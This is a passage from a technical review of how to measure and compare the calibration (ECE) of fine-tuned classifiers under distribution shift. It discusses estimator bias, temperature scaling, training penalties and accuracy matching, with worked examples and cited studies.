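| A small question set | 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 12 |

Real models spread their confidence more widely, which lowers these figures somewhat. Even so, with 100 bins, a model that stayed perfectly calibrated would appear 2.5 points worse calibrated on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, only because the test set is smaller. Using 10 bins avoids most of this but lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within each bin. When Minderer and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other numbers of bins, the ranking by ECE changed, but the set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE rarely did.

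Small test sets also make real miscalibration hard to detect. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting a true calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, the error had to exceed 10 points to be reliably detected.

### Temperature scaling moves predictions between bins

Recalibration changes the sampling noise in the ECE estimate as well as the model's confidence. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with confidence above 0.9, and gets 70% right. With 10 equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in one bin, and ECE almost exactly equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Now suppose that temperature scaling spreads the predictions evenly over the six bins from 0.4 to 1.0 and makes the model perfectly calibrated. Its expected ECE is then about 2.6 percentage points, all from sampling noise. If the predictions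 had stayed in one calibrated bin, the expected ECE would have been 1.2 points.

Spreading the predictions out can also expose errors that used to cancel within a single bin. Equal-mass bins have the same problem, because temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, and so which predictions share a bin. A recalibrated ECE of 2 or 3 points on a small test set may therefore come mostly from the floor set by sampling noise. Recalibration also lowers a less accurate model's confidence towards 0.5, where this floor is highest, so the more accurate of two recalibrated models can still have the lower ECE.

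### Less biased estimators

The simplest precaution is to report the floor next to the ECE. The floor is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have scored with the same confidences and bins. It can be estimated by repeatedly drawing each answer as right with a probability equal to the model's confidence and recomputing ECE. Reporting the floor shows the bias but does not remove it.

Debiased estimators subtract the expected noise from each bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma analyse one from meteorology, which takes the squared gap between mean confidence and observed accuracy $\hat{y}$ in a bin of $m$ predictions and subtracts $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})/(m-1)$. If 67 predictions have mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.66, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0034, which leaves 0.0002. They prove that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead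 of in proportion to it. But the guarantee is for squared calibration error, and their version for ordinary ECE is a heuristic. The estimate can also be negative, and errors that cancel inside a bin remain hidden.

Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. A drop suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate. In simulations based on real image classifiers, the method's mean absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the debiased estimator, although the debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. The method assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, and they explicitly set distribution shift aside when justifying this assumption. On shifted data, a model may really be less accurate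 on some of its most confident answers, which would make the method stop adding bins too early. The method can also give each model a different number of bins.

Kernel estimators drop the bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence level from all the predictions, giving nearby ones more weight. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, prove that their estimator's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the floor of binned ECE shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The user must choose how wide a range counts as nearby, and a poor choice can be worse than binning. In tests by Roelofs and colleagues on realistic models, the kernel method had much larger bias than any binned method. Smooth ECE, a related measure, chooses the width automatically but reports a smoothed quantity instead of the usual ECE.

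Two papers from 2026 avoid the upward bias in different ways. Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence, subtract each prediction's confidence from its outcome, and average the products of neighbouring differences. In a calibrated model, neighbouring differences are independent and centred on zero, so their products average out to zero. Where the model is overconfident, both differences tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The average approximates squared calibration error and doesn't require choosing bins.

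*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-validation to estimate calibration error. It uses four-fifths of the test data to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident. Each remaining prediction then contributes confidence minus outcome if it falls in an overconfident region, and outcome minus confidence otherwise. If the model is calibrated, these terms average zero whatever the learned regions are, so noise cannot inflate the estimate. Mistakes about the regions can only lower the estimate on average. For two-class problems, the estimate typically recovered 84% of the true error.

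Their benchmark also gives some support to ordinary binning. They tested 17 estimators on 176 two-class models of tabular data, simulating outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the simulated test sets. But 15 equal-mass bins were statistically tied in accuracy with the default version of Berta and colleagues' method. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) finds that a smoothed version of ECE, designed to fix a theoretical defect, does not differ appreciably from the binned estimate. When comparing fine-tuning methods, changing the estimator probably matters less than having enough shifted examples and using the same bins for every method.

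### Is a difference larger than chance?

Even an unbiased estimate varies from one test set to another. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy. With 60% accuracy on 1,000 examples, its standard error is about 1.5 points. If two methods were tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points.

Testing both methods on the same examples reduces the sampling noise in the comparison, because two fine-tuned versions of one model get mostly the same questions right. If they disagree on correctness for only 10% of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 1 point. A paired bootstrap applies the same pairing to ECE by drawing a new test set from the old one with replacement, computing both ECEs on it and recording the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle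 95% of the differences form a confidence interval for the difference in ECE.

A bootstrap interval for the difference in ECE is fairly trustworthy when both methods are clearly miscalibrated. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals for a single model contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. A perfectly calibrated model with an expected ECE of 4.8 points averages about 6.8 on bootstrap samples, so the interval lies well above the true value of zero. These biases cancel in a paired difference only if noise alone would give the two models similar ECEs, which it may not if their accuracies differ. Sun and colleagues derive an interval that accounts for this behaviour near zero, but it applies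 to squared calibration error.

A bootstrap over test examples also treats the trained networks as fixed. Fine-tuning with a different random seed changes the order of the training data and any random starting weights, which gives a different network with a different ECE. Only repeated training runs can measure that variation, and it can be large. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* reports a calibration statistic other than ECE for five training runs of the same network. The statistic ranged from 0.023 to 0.057, and a perfectly calibrated network would stay below 0.043 in 95% of tests. A single run could therefore have passed or failed depending on the seed. Averaging over seeds does not lower the noise floor, because every run is evaluated on the same finite test set.

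## What in-domain temperature scaling removes and what it leaves

ECE also depends on a model's overall confidence, which temperature scaling adjusts with one number. Fitting a separate temperature in-domain for each fine-tuning method prevents a method from looking better calibrated merely because it is less confident everywhere. But one temperature cannot correct errors that differ between examples, and in-domain data gives no information about the overconfidence that a shift will add.

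### The procedure

In a comparison of fine-tuning methods, recalibration takes four steps:

1. Hold out labelled in-domain examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
2. Fit a temperature $T$ for each finished model on those examples.
3. Apply that $T$ to every test set, in-domain and shifted, without refitting.
4. Compute ECE from the new probabilities, using the same bins for every method.

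The temperature has to be fitted on examples the model was not trained on. A fine-tuned network often gets nearly all its training examples right, so a temperature fitted on those would leave its confidence too high on new ones. For robust methods that average the weights of two models, the temperature should be fitted after the averaging, which changes the logits.

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it needs little data. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on a tenth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested on the rest. They also removed distorted copies of the fitting images from their shifted test sets. *Beyond Accuracy* used only 400 clean satellite images per dataset to fit temperatures. At 84% accuracy, a set that size includes about 64 wrong answers, so some of the fitted temperatures may be noisy.

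Minimising cross-entropy loss, the usual way to fit $T$, is the same as maximising the likelihood of the correct labels. It does not make mean confidence exactly equal to accuracy. With two classes, let $d_i$ be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit for example $i$, $c_i$ the confidence after scaling, and $z_i$ 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. At the best temperature, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives

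$$\sum_i d_i \,(c_i - z_i) = 0$$

The errors balance only when weighted by $d_i$, so the most confident answers have the most influence. A few very confident mistakes can raise the temperature and leave the other answers slightly underconfident.

One could instead choose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the held-out data. That optimises the metric papers report, but ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses a bin edge, and the chosen temperature depends on the binning. The loss varies smoothly, has one minimum and needs no bins. ECE and loss can also move in opposite directions. Under the heaviest cloud in *Beyond Accuracy*, temperature scaling raised ECE by about a point on average over 16 models but lowered the average loss. Nearly all of that drop came from one model, which shows how much a few confident errors can affect likelihood.

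### What one number can and cannot correct

Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so dividing the logits by $T$ divides every such log ratio by $T$. If a model's log ratios are all inflated by the same factor, one temperature corrects them completely. Suppose a two-class model is right 91% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, 75% of the time at 0.90 and 60% of the time at 0.70. Setting $T = 2$ turns those confidences into 0.91, 0.75 and 0.60.

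A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same model. For example, a two-class model might be right 60% of the time at confidence 0.70 but 96% of the time at 0.90. Correcting the less confident answers takes a temperature of about 2.1, while correcting the more confident ones takes about 0.7. Any temperature above 1 improves calibration for the less confident answers and worsens it for the more confident ones.

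A less visible problem is that inputs with the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Suppose that, after scaling, a two-class model gives every answer confidence 0.80. Half of the in-domain inputs are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 65% right. In-domain accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero. If 90% of the shifted inputs are hard, accuracy falls to 68% and ECE rises to 12 points. The model's accuracy on each kind of input is unchanged, but its underconfidence on easy inputs no longer fully offsets its overconfidence on hard ones.

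In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) found this in a real network. They used ImageNet-C, which distorts ImageNet's images with noise, blur, weather effects and so on at five levels of severity. They treated the clean images and each distortion at each severity as separate domains, 76 in all. When they fitted one temperature to the pooled data, the network was well calibrated on the pool but much worse on individual domains. In their main experiment, which averaged ECE over the domains that supplied the fitting data, the single temperature reduced a ResNet-50's ECE only from 7.4 points to 5.8. The ECE of another network, BiT, barely changed (6.9 before, 7.0 after).

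Calibration error can also vary systematically within one dataset. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reviews work on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. These networks are often underconfident in-domain, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy correlates with how many links a node has and how often linked nodes share a label. A shift that changes the pattern of links would also change the best temperature.

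### Two methods with different levels of confidence

Two fine-tuning methods, A and B, can have the same accuracy, 80% in-domain and 60% on shifted data, while B is less confident than A on both datasets.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain mean confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Shifted mean confidence | 85% | 70% |
| Shifted confidence gap, raw | 25 points | 10 points |
| Shifted mean confidence after in-domain recalibration | 75% | 75% |
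| Shifted confidence gap after recalibration | 15 points | 15 points |

Under shift, A is overconfident by 25 points and B by 10. This 15-point difference comes from in-domain miscalibration: before the shift, A is already overconfident by 10 points and B is underconfident by 5. After in-domain temperature scaling corrects these errors, both methods are overconfident by 15 points under shift. For both, the shift lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by only 5, so neither handles the shift better than the other.

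The example assumes that recalibration changes mean confidence by the same number of points on shifted data as it does in-domain, which is 10 down for A and 5 up for B. This is only approximately true, because a temperature rescales logits rather than adding a fixed amount to confidence. The approximation is good in the simplest case, with two classes and the same confidence for every input in a dataset. A's temperature is then 1.58 and B's is 0.79, and their mean confidences on shifted data become 74.9% and 74.4%.

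The approximation fails when confidence is spread differently on the two datasets. Suppose A's 85% on shifted data is an average of 99.9% on half the answers and 70.1% on the other half. The same temperature of 1.58 lowers the near-certain answers only to 98.7% and the others to 63.1%. Mean confidence is 81%, and the gap is 21 points instead of 15. B would keep an advantage of about 6 points, less than half of the original 15. Means are not enough to predict the result, so researchers have to recompute ECE from the rescaled logits.

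B could also have a real advantage. If its confidence had fallen by 20 points under the shift, as accuracy did, its calibration gap after recalibration would have been at most a few points. In-domain recalibration mostly preserves that kind of advantage.

### Three readings of ECE on shifted data

A researcher with labelled shifted data can compute ECE on it in three ways: with the model as trained (raw ECE), with the in-domain temperature (recalibrated ECE), or with an oracle temperature fitted on the shifted data. The oracle temperature can't be used in deployment, because fitting it requires labels that aren't available in advance, but it shows how much of the error a single temperature could have removed.

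| Pattern on shifted data | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Raw ECE above recalibrated ECE | The model was overconfident in-domain, and correcting that also helped under shift |
| Raw ECE below recalibrated ECE | The model was underconfident in-domain, and this hid some of its overconfidence under shift |
| Recalibrated ECE well above ECE at the oracle temperature | The shift changed the relation between overall confidence and accuracy |
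| ECE at the oracle temperature well above the noise floor | Errors differ between examples in ways that one temperature cannot correct |

If two methods differ in raw ECE but not in recalibrated ECE, the difference was in their in-domain level of confidence. If they still differ after recalibration but agree at the oracle temperature, one method's confidence followed accuracy more closely as the data changed. When the methods have similar accuracy, this is what most readers understand a paper to mean by "better calibrated under shift".

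Differences between ECE readings can't be treated as shares that add up to a total, because ECE takes absolute values and part of any correction that crosses zero cancels out. Suppose a model is underconfident by 5 points on every shifted input, and recalibration makes it overconfident by 5. ECE is 5 points before and after, although the temperature moved confidence by 10 points. The signed confidence gap would show the change, so it should be reported next to each reading. The noise floor also differs between readings.

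Fitting an oracle temperature on the same examples used to measure ECE makes the model look slightly better calibrated than it is. Fitting it on half of the shifted data and measuring ECE on the other half avoids this. The temperature that minimizes ECE on a dataset gives a lower bound on the ECE that any single temperature can reach on that dataset, but a temperature chosen by likelihood may not.

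### Underconfidence that looks like robustness

Whether an in-domain temperature helps under shift depends largely on whether it is above or below 1. Shifts usually lower accuracy more than confidence. If a model was overconfident in-domain, its temperature is above 1 and lowers its confidence, which also helps under shift, though usually not enough. If the model was underconfident, its temperature is below 1 and raises its confidence, which usually leaves it overconfident under shift.

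The results in Hekler and colleagues' *Beyond Overconfidence* fit this account. The paper compares three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones, ResNet, Vision Transformer (ViT) and Swin Transformer. The recent ones are the underconfident models whose ECE fell on ImageNet-V2. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's in-domain ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6, and ViT's from 3.8 to 2.1. On ImageNet-C, the older models' raw ECE rose steadily as the distortion became more severe, while the recent models' raw ECE fell, again largely because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence.

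After recalibration on clean images, the recent models did well at the two mildest levels of distortion, but the benefit shrank as distortion increased. At severity levels 4 and 5, recalibration raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. More flexible calibrators also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. In tests on real photographs, temperature scaling greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on the much harder ImageNet-A. EVA's calibration got worse even on ImageNet-V2. ResNet and ViT improved on both datasets, though less on ImageNet-A.

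Raw ECE exaggerated the recent models' robustness, but they kept some advantage after recalibration, with lower ECE than the older models even under severe shift. Part of this remaining advantage may come from accuracy, since the recent models were also more accurate, at least on ImageNet, where ConvNeXt scored 86.2% and ViT 81.8%.

Architecture alone does not determine whether a model will be underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the difference to training, particularly to extensive pretraining on data similar to the test images. Fine-tuning the same network in two ways could therefore produce one overconfident model and one underconfident model, and it would take measurement to find out.

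The satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* provide a case where recalibration changes the winner. The study trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 frozen image models, so it did not test full fine-tuning. Under cloud, most of the models became badly overconfident. The model with the lowest raw ECE under moderate and heavy cloud was Swin-Tiny, which also had the highest ECE on clean images, at 6.4 points. The temperature raised its ECE under cloud, which suggests that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images. Adding the reported effect of scaling to each model's raw ECE gives these figures, in points:

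| Model | Cloud level 3, raw | Cloud level 3, recalibrated | Cloud level 5, raw | Cloud level 5, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 9 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
| ViT-L/16 | 21 | 22 | 35 | 36 |
| ResNet-50 | 27 | 25 | 39 | 36 |

After recalibration, Swin-Tiny was still ahead at level 3, but its lead over the next-best model, ViT-L/16, halved from 12 points to 6. At level 5, where the cloud covers almost everything, it fell from first place to sixth. Recalibration changed little for most of the other models because their ECE on clean images was already low. The fitted temperatures did not account for the drop in mean accuracy under cloud, from 84% on clean images to 34% at level 3.

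*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports the same direction of error for chest X-rays. It fitted temperatures on one dataset, CheXpert, and applied them unchanged to another, MIMIC-CXR. All the fitted temperatures it lists, for two networks and two diagnoses, were between 0.75 and 0.82, so both networks were underconfident in-domain. On MIMIC-CXR, scaling had mixed effects on ECE but consistently raised the networks' confidence in their wrong answers. Any temperature below 1 raises confidence in this way, so the ECE result is better evidence about the shift, though it is inconclusive.

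Some robustness techniques directly cause underconfidence. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from some of the training images so that the network would rely more on shapes, which survive most shifts. The more detail they removed, the more underconfident the network became in-domain. To correct this, whenever a training update would increase a measure of in-domain calibration error, they removed the part of the update responsible. Researchers who used the filtering without this correction, and reported only raw ECE on shifted data, could mistake the underconfidence for better calibration under shift.

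### Training penalties on confidence

Many methods lower confidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among all the classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. An L1 penalty discourages large logits. CaRot's training loss also includes a term that curbs overconfidence.

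Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, whose subtitle is "Do Not Be Afraid of Overconfidence", tested whether these penalties still help when the user also recalibrates. They trained networks with plain cross-entropy or with one of the three penalties on three sets of small images and one set of newsgroup posts. They then fitted a temperature for each on held-out data. These are the averages over five training runs on two of the image sets, with accuracy and ECE in percent:

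| Dataset and training loss | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Temperature | Recalibrated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 90.5 | 6.4 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 90.1 | 2.7 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 norm | 90.1 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 87.8 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 64.6 | 19.5 | 2.19 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 63.7 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
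| CIFAR-100, L1 norm | 63.1 | 8.1 | 1.24 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 60.4 | 2.3 | 0.97 | 2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing had less than half the ECE of plain cross-entropy before recalibration but more than twice as much after it. Each penalty had lower raw ECE than cross-entropy on all four datasets. After recalibration, a penalty had lower ECE in only one of the 12 comparisons, the L1 norm on the newsgroup posts, and label smoothing tied with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. The raw comparison also favoured the penalties because Wang and colleagues had chosen the penalty strengths using ECE on the test data.

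The accuracies are mostly close, so they cannot explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalties destroy information. Networks learn easy examples early and hard ones later. Under plain cross-entropy, the largest logit varies widely across examples and tends to be higher for those learned early. Label smoothing and the L1 norm compress these logits into a narrow range where easy and hard examples look much alike. Average confidence then matches average accuracy, but the logits retain little information about difficulty for temperature scaling to use.

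They also measured the lowest in-domain ECE that any temperature could reach, choosing an oracle temperature on the test set after each epoch. With label smoothing, this ECE began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing. A poorly chosen temperature therefore cannot explain the rise.

Wang and colleagues tried an "inverse" focal loss, which puts extra weight on confident examples. It generally made raw ECE worse but gave lower recalibrated ECE than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets. It did not lower recalibrated ECE on the other two datasets, so increasing overconfidence does not reliably improve calibration either.

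These tests were all in-domain and used small networks trained from scratch. Roschewitz and colleagues covered shifted data and fine-tuned models. Combining label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy (overly certain) predictions gave the best raw calibration under shift, but they concluded that such training methods are unnecessary when the user recalibrates afterwards. This agrees with the in-domain results, though they concluded only that the penalties become redundant, not that they do harm.

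### Calibrators that adapt to the shift

If the best temperature changes with the data, a calibrator could try to predict it. Yu and colleagues' method fits a separate temperature for each of several labelled domains, then trains a linear regression to predict that temperature from the network's internal features. Each new input gets its own predicted temperature, so its domain doesn't need to be known. The method can work very well when the new domain resembles the known ones. On microscope images of cells from 14 unseen experimental batches, one network's average ECE was 24.5 points uncalibrated, 13.1 with a single temperature and 5.4 with predicted ones. The gain was much smaller on unseen kinds or severities of distortion in ImageNet-C, where a ResNet-50's ECE fell from 5.7 points to 4.6.

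Most users do not have labelled data from several domains, and Roschewitz and colleagues call requiring it highly impractical. Other calibrators raise the temperature for inputs whose features lie far from familiar examples, or compute a temperature for each input from the size of its logits. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests on real shifts, recent calibrators of this type did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Adding a small set of unrelated texture photographs to the calibration data helped a single model most, and it worked with every calibrator they tried. It probably lowers confidence in general, since no class fits a texture.

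A comparison of fine-tuning methods should apply the same calibrator to every model. Otherwise, improvements due to the calibrator can be mistaken for effects of the fine-tuning method. An adaptive calibrator is also a useful baseline. If it lowers the standard fine-tuned model's ECE under shift to that of a robust method, the robust method's calibration gain was available without changing how the model was trained.

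### Models deployed without recalibration

Raw ECE is still reasonable to report because many people deploy a fine-tuned model without recalibrating it, and raw ECE measures the calibration errors they will meet. They may also lack access to the logits, as with some models that a company hosts. In-domain recalibration left EVA and Swin-Tiny worse calibrated under severe shift, so a user who skips it may be better off. Hekler and colleagues add that underconfidence can be an advantage in medicine, where a cautious prediction is often preferable to an overconfident one.

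For someone choosing between two finished models that they will not modify, raw ECE on data like theirs is the relevant figure. But it does not necessarily show which training method produces better calibration. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has labelled in-domain data and can usually hold out a few hundred examples. A temperature fitted to those examples is therefore the baseline for a new training method that lowers ECE only by lowering overall confidence.

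A user who expects a shift can choose a higher temperature than the one fitted in-domain. In the two-method example, with two classes and constant confidence, dividing method A's logits by about 2 lowers its mean confidence to 75% in-domain and 70% on shifted data, the same as method B's raw figures. Without retraining, the user gets B's 10-point gap under shift, along with its 5 points of underconfidence in-domain.

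## Ways of matching accuracy, and what each one compares

Recalibration gives fine-tuning methods a comparable level of confidence in-domain, but it leaves their accuracy unchanged. To control for accuracy, a researcher can choose models with equal accuracy, compare each model's ECE with the ECE expected from its accuracy, or adjust the evaluation data until both models have the same accuracy. These procedures measure different things, so depending on which one is used, two perfectly calibrated models can appear equal, or either one can appear 10 or 20 points worse than the other.

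### Choosing models that tie

A researcher who saves the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training data) of a fine-tuning run gets a series of checkpoints, each with its own accuracy and ECE. Runs with other learning rates or penalty strengths add more checkpoints. Matching means choosing one checkpoint per method so that their accuracies on a dataset differ by no more than a small tolerance, and then comparing their ECEs on that dataset. Every prediction still counts once, and both ECEs are values that a user of those models would encounter. If both models are overconfident in every bin, the difference in ECE equals the difference in mean confidence, to within the tolerance.

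Researchers can also match models by changing their size. An ensemble averages the probabilities of separately trained networks, and earlier work credited ensembles with better calibration under shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single larger network would do as well. It compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wide network that had almost the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on its replication, CIFAR-10.1. Both improved on a single small network, and on largely the same images (the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1). Across larger collections of models, ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted data than single models with similar in-domain calibration.

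Models with equal accuracy can differ in confidence. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) varied the strength of a training penalty that discourages large differences between logits. As the strength rose from 0.05 to 0.125, a language model's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge stayed between 80.3% and 82.3%, while its ECE fell from 12.6 points to 2.4. Runs matched on accuracy to within two points can therefore differ in ECE by about ten points.

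A single training run can also contain several checkpoints that match a method's accuracy. Suppose that accuracy on shifted data rises from 58% to 63% during standard fine-tuning and then falls, passing through 60% twice. The model's mean confidence is 66% the first time and 80% the second. A robust method with 60% accuracy and 70% confidence then has a confidence gap of 10 points, which is worse than the early checkpoint's 6 but better than the late checkpoint's 20. The example exaggerates the late rise in ECE that Xie and colleagues found.

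Fitting an in-domain temperature for each matched checkpoint removes much of this arbitrariness, because the late checkpoint is probably overconfident in-domain too, but some remains. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured, after each one, how well their confidence ranked good outputs above bad ones. The score, which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for an ideal one, fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. A temperature mostly changes the level of confidence rather than the ranking, so it could not repair a loss of that size.

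The remaining safeguard is a selection rule that the researcher fixes in advance and applies to every method. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recommends choosing the epoch that best separates right from wrong answers and then recalibrating, which doesn't involve matching. Calibration error and the error from poor separation reach their minimums at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that choosing checkpoints by validation perplexity (a measure of loss on held-out text) and by validation accuracy can give different trade-offs between in-domain and shifted performance.

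### Matching in-domain or shifted accuracy

In-domain accuracy is easier to match because it needs no labelled shifted data. But robust methods are designed to do better on shifted data than their in-domain accuracy would suggest, so two methods that tie in-domain will usually not tie under shift. The two methods in the earlier example, with 58% and 63% accuracy on shifted data, could both have 82% in-domain, and matching them there would not remove the five-point effect of accuracy on ECE. An in-domain match shows how the calibration of two models with equal in-domain accuracy differs once the data changes, which is a reasonable practical question, but it does not show whether accuracy explains the whole difference.

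Removing accuracy's contribution requires models with equal accuracy on the shifted data itself. Finding them takes labels, and if the same examples are then used to compute ECE, chance affects both steps. On 1,000 examples with 60% accuracy, the standard error of accuracy is about 1.5 points, so two models that tie in the sample may really differ by a couple of points. Choosing the checkpoints on one half of the data and measuring on the other avoids the bias from reusing examples. Accuracy should also match on each shifted dataset separately, because two models can tie on average while one is ten points ahead on sketches and ten behind on unusual poses.

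Sometimes no available models from the two methods have the same accuracy. CaRot, the robust method in the earlier comparison, had 62.6% accuracy on shifted data, against 57.5% for standard fine-tuning. A researcher could stop CaRot early or weaken it until it falls to 57.5%, but nobody would deploy that model. Tuning the standard method harder is fairer, if any of its checkpoints reaches 62%. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes interpolating between the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model, which seems to make matching easy. Each mixing proportion gives a model with its own accuracy, without further training. But mixing the weights is itself a robust fine-tuning method, so a baseline matched this way is no longer standard fine-tuning.

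Matching downwards can also mislead about the finished models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested large pretrained image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Midway through, the networks were more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. By the end of training this advantage had vanished, although accuracy had risen on both datasets. Some of the advantage remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant advantage. A researcher who stops a pretrained network early to match a weaker rival may therefore measure it at its most robust, and credit the method with robustness that the finished model lacks. Andreassen and colleagues studied only accuracy, but nothing suggests that confidence is more stable during training.

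### The accuracy-calibration plane

A researcher can plot classification error against ECE for many models and check whether a method departs from the common trend, instead of matching the models' accuracy. Minderer and colleagues did this in 2021 for 180 image models from 16 families, each a set of models with the same basic design in several sizes. They evaluated the models on ImageNet and 78 other datasets. All the models were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet except CLIP, which they used zero-shot.

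Before recalibration, differences in overall confidence made several model families overlap in the plane of accuracy and calibration. Temperature scaling separated them. Vision Transformers (ViT) were then better calibrated at any given accuracy than BiT, a family of convolutional networks from Google. Within most families, larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, so changing a BiT model's size moved it along BiT's curve and never onto ViT's.

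Minderer and colleagues also used the plane to test pretraining as an explanation for differences in calibration. BiT models come pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data raised accuracy, but the smallest network's ECE after temperature scaling barely changed, at 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 percentage points. A larger BiT network's ECE varied more, at 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 points, but showed no trend. Longer pretraining moved models along the curve. In one pair, error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 1.9 points to 2.8. If a fine-tuning method did the same, a table of accuracy and ECE would show a gain and a loss, while the plane would show that the method had only moved along an existing trade-off.

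To turn the picture into a number, one can fit a line through the baseline models and take each model's distance from it. Minderer and colleagues did so for two other measures, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, by subtracting the value that a linear fit on classification error predicted. For ECE on shifted data the equivalent is

$$r(f) = \mathrm{ECE}(f) - \gamma\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(f)\bigr)$$

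where $\gamma(a)$ is the ECE that the baseline models would lead one to expect at accuracy $a$. A negative $r$ means that the model is better calibrated than its accuracy predicts. Accuracy enters as a predictor, so no two models have to tie. This is also the weakness of the approach, because the answer depends on which models define the baseline and on how well the line fits.

A hypothetical example shows how raw ECE behaves when plotted against accuracy. Suppose that every standard fine-tuned model has 75% mean confidence on shifted data and is overconfident in every bin, while accuracy ranges from 54% to 64%. The trend line for ECE is then exactly 75 minus accuracy. A robust model with 63% accuracy and the same confidence has an ECE of 12 points and lies on the line, so the plot correctly shows no separate calibration gain. Raising the temperature of the standard model with 58% accuracy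 until its mean confidence is 70% lowers its ECE from 17 points to 12, provided it is still overconfident in every bin. This puts it 5 points below the line without any training. If the researcher first fits an in-domain temperature to both the original and the rescaled model, they become identical again and the apparent gain disappears.

Among real networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent showed a similar effect. It was the only family in the 2021 study trained with label smoothing. It was strongly underconfident, and its raw ECE could improve as images became more distorted. Minderer and colleagues then trained EfficientNets with different amounts of label smoothing. Before recalibration, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the strength of the distortion. After in-domain temperature scaling, the model without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every distortion level.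 The plane is therefore informative about fine-tuning methods only if its vertical axis shows recalibrated ECE.

The baseline can also go out of date. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues concluded that highly accurate networks had no general tendency to be poorly calibrated. They suggested that architecture was a major determinant of calibration and that the best-calibrated families were non-convolutional. In 2025, by contrast, Hekler and colleagues found that among six image models on ImageNet, the more accurate recent ones had higher raw ECE because they were underconfident. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Neither result refutes the 2021 measurements, but a trend fitted to one collection of models on one task is a poor baseline for another.

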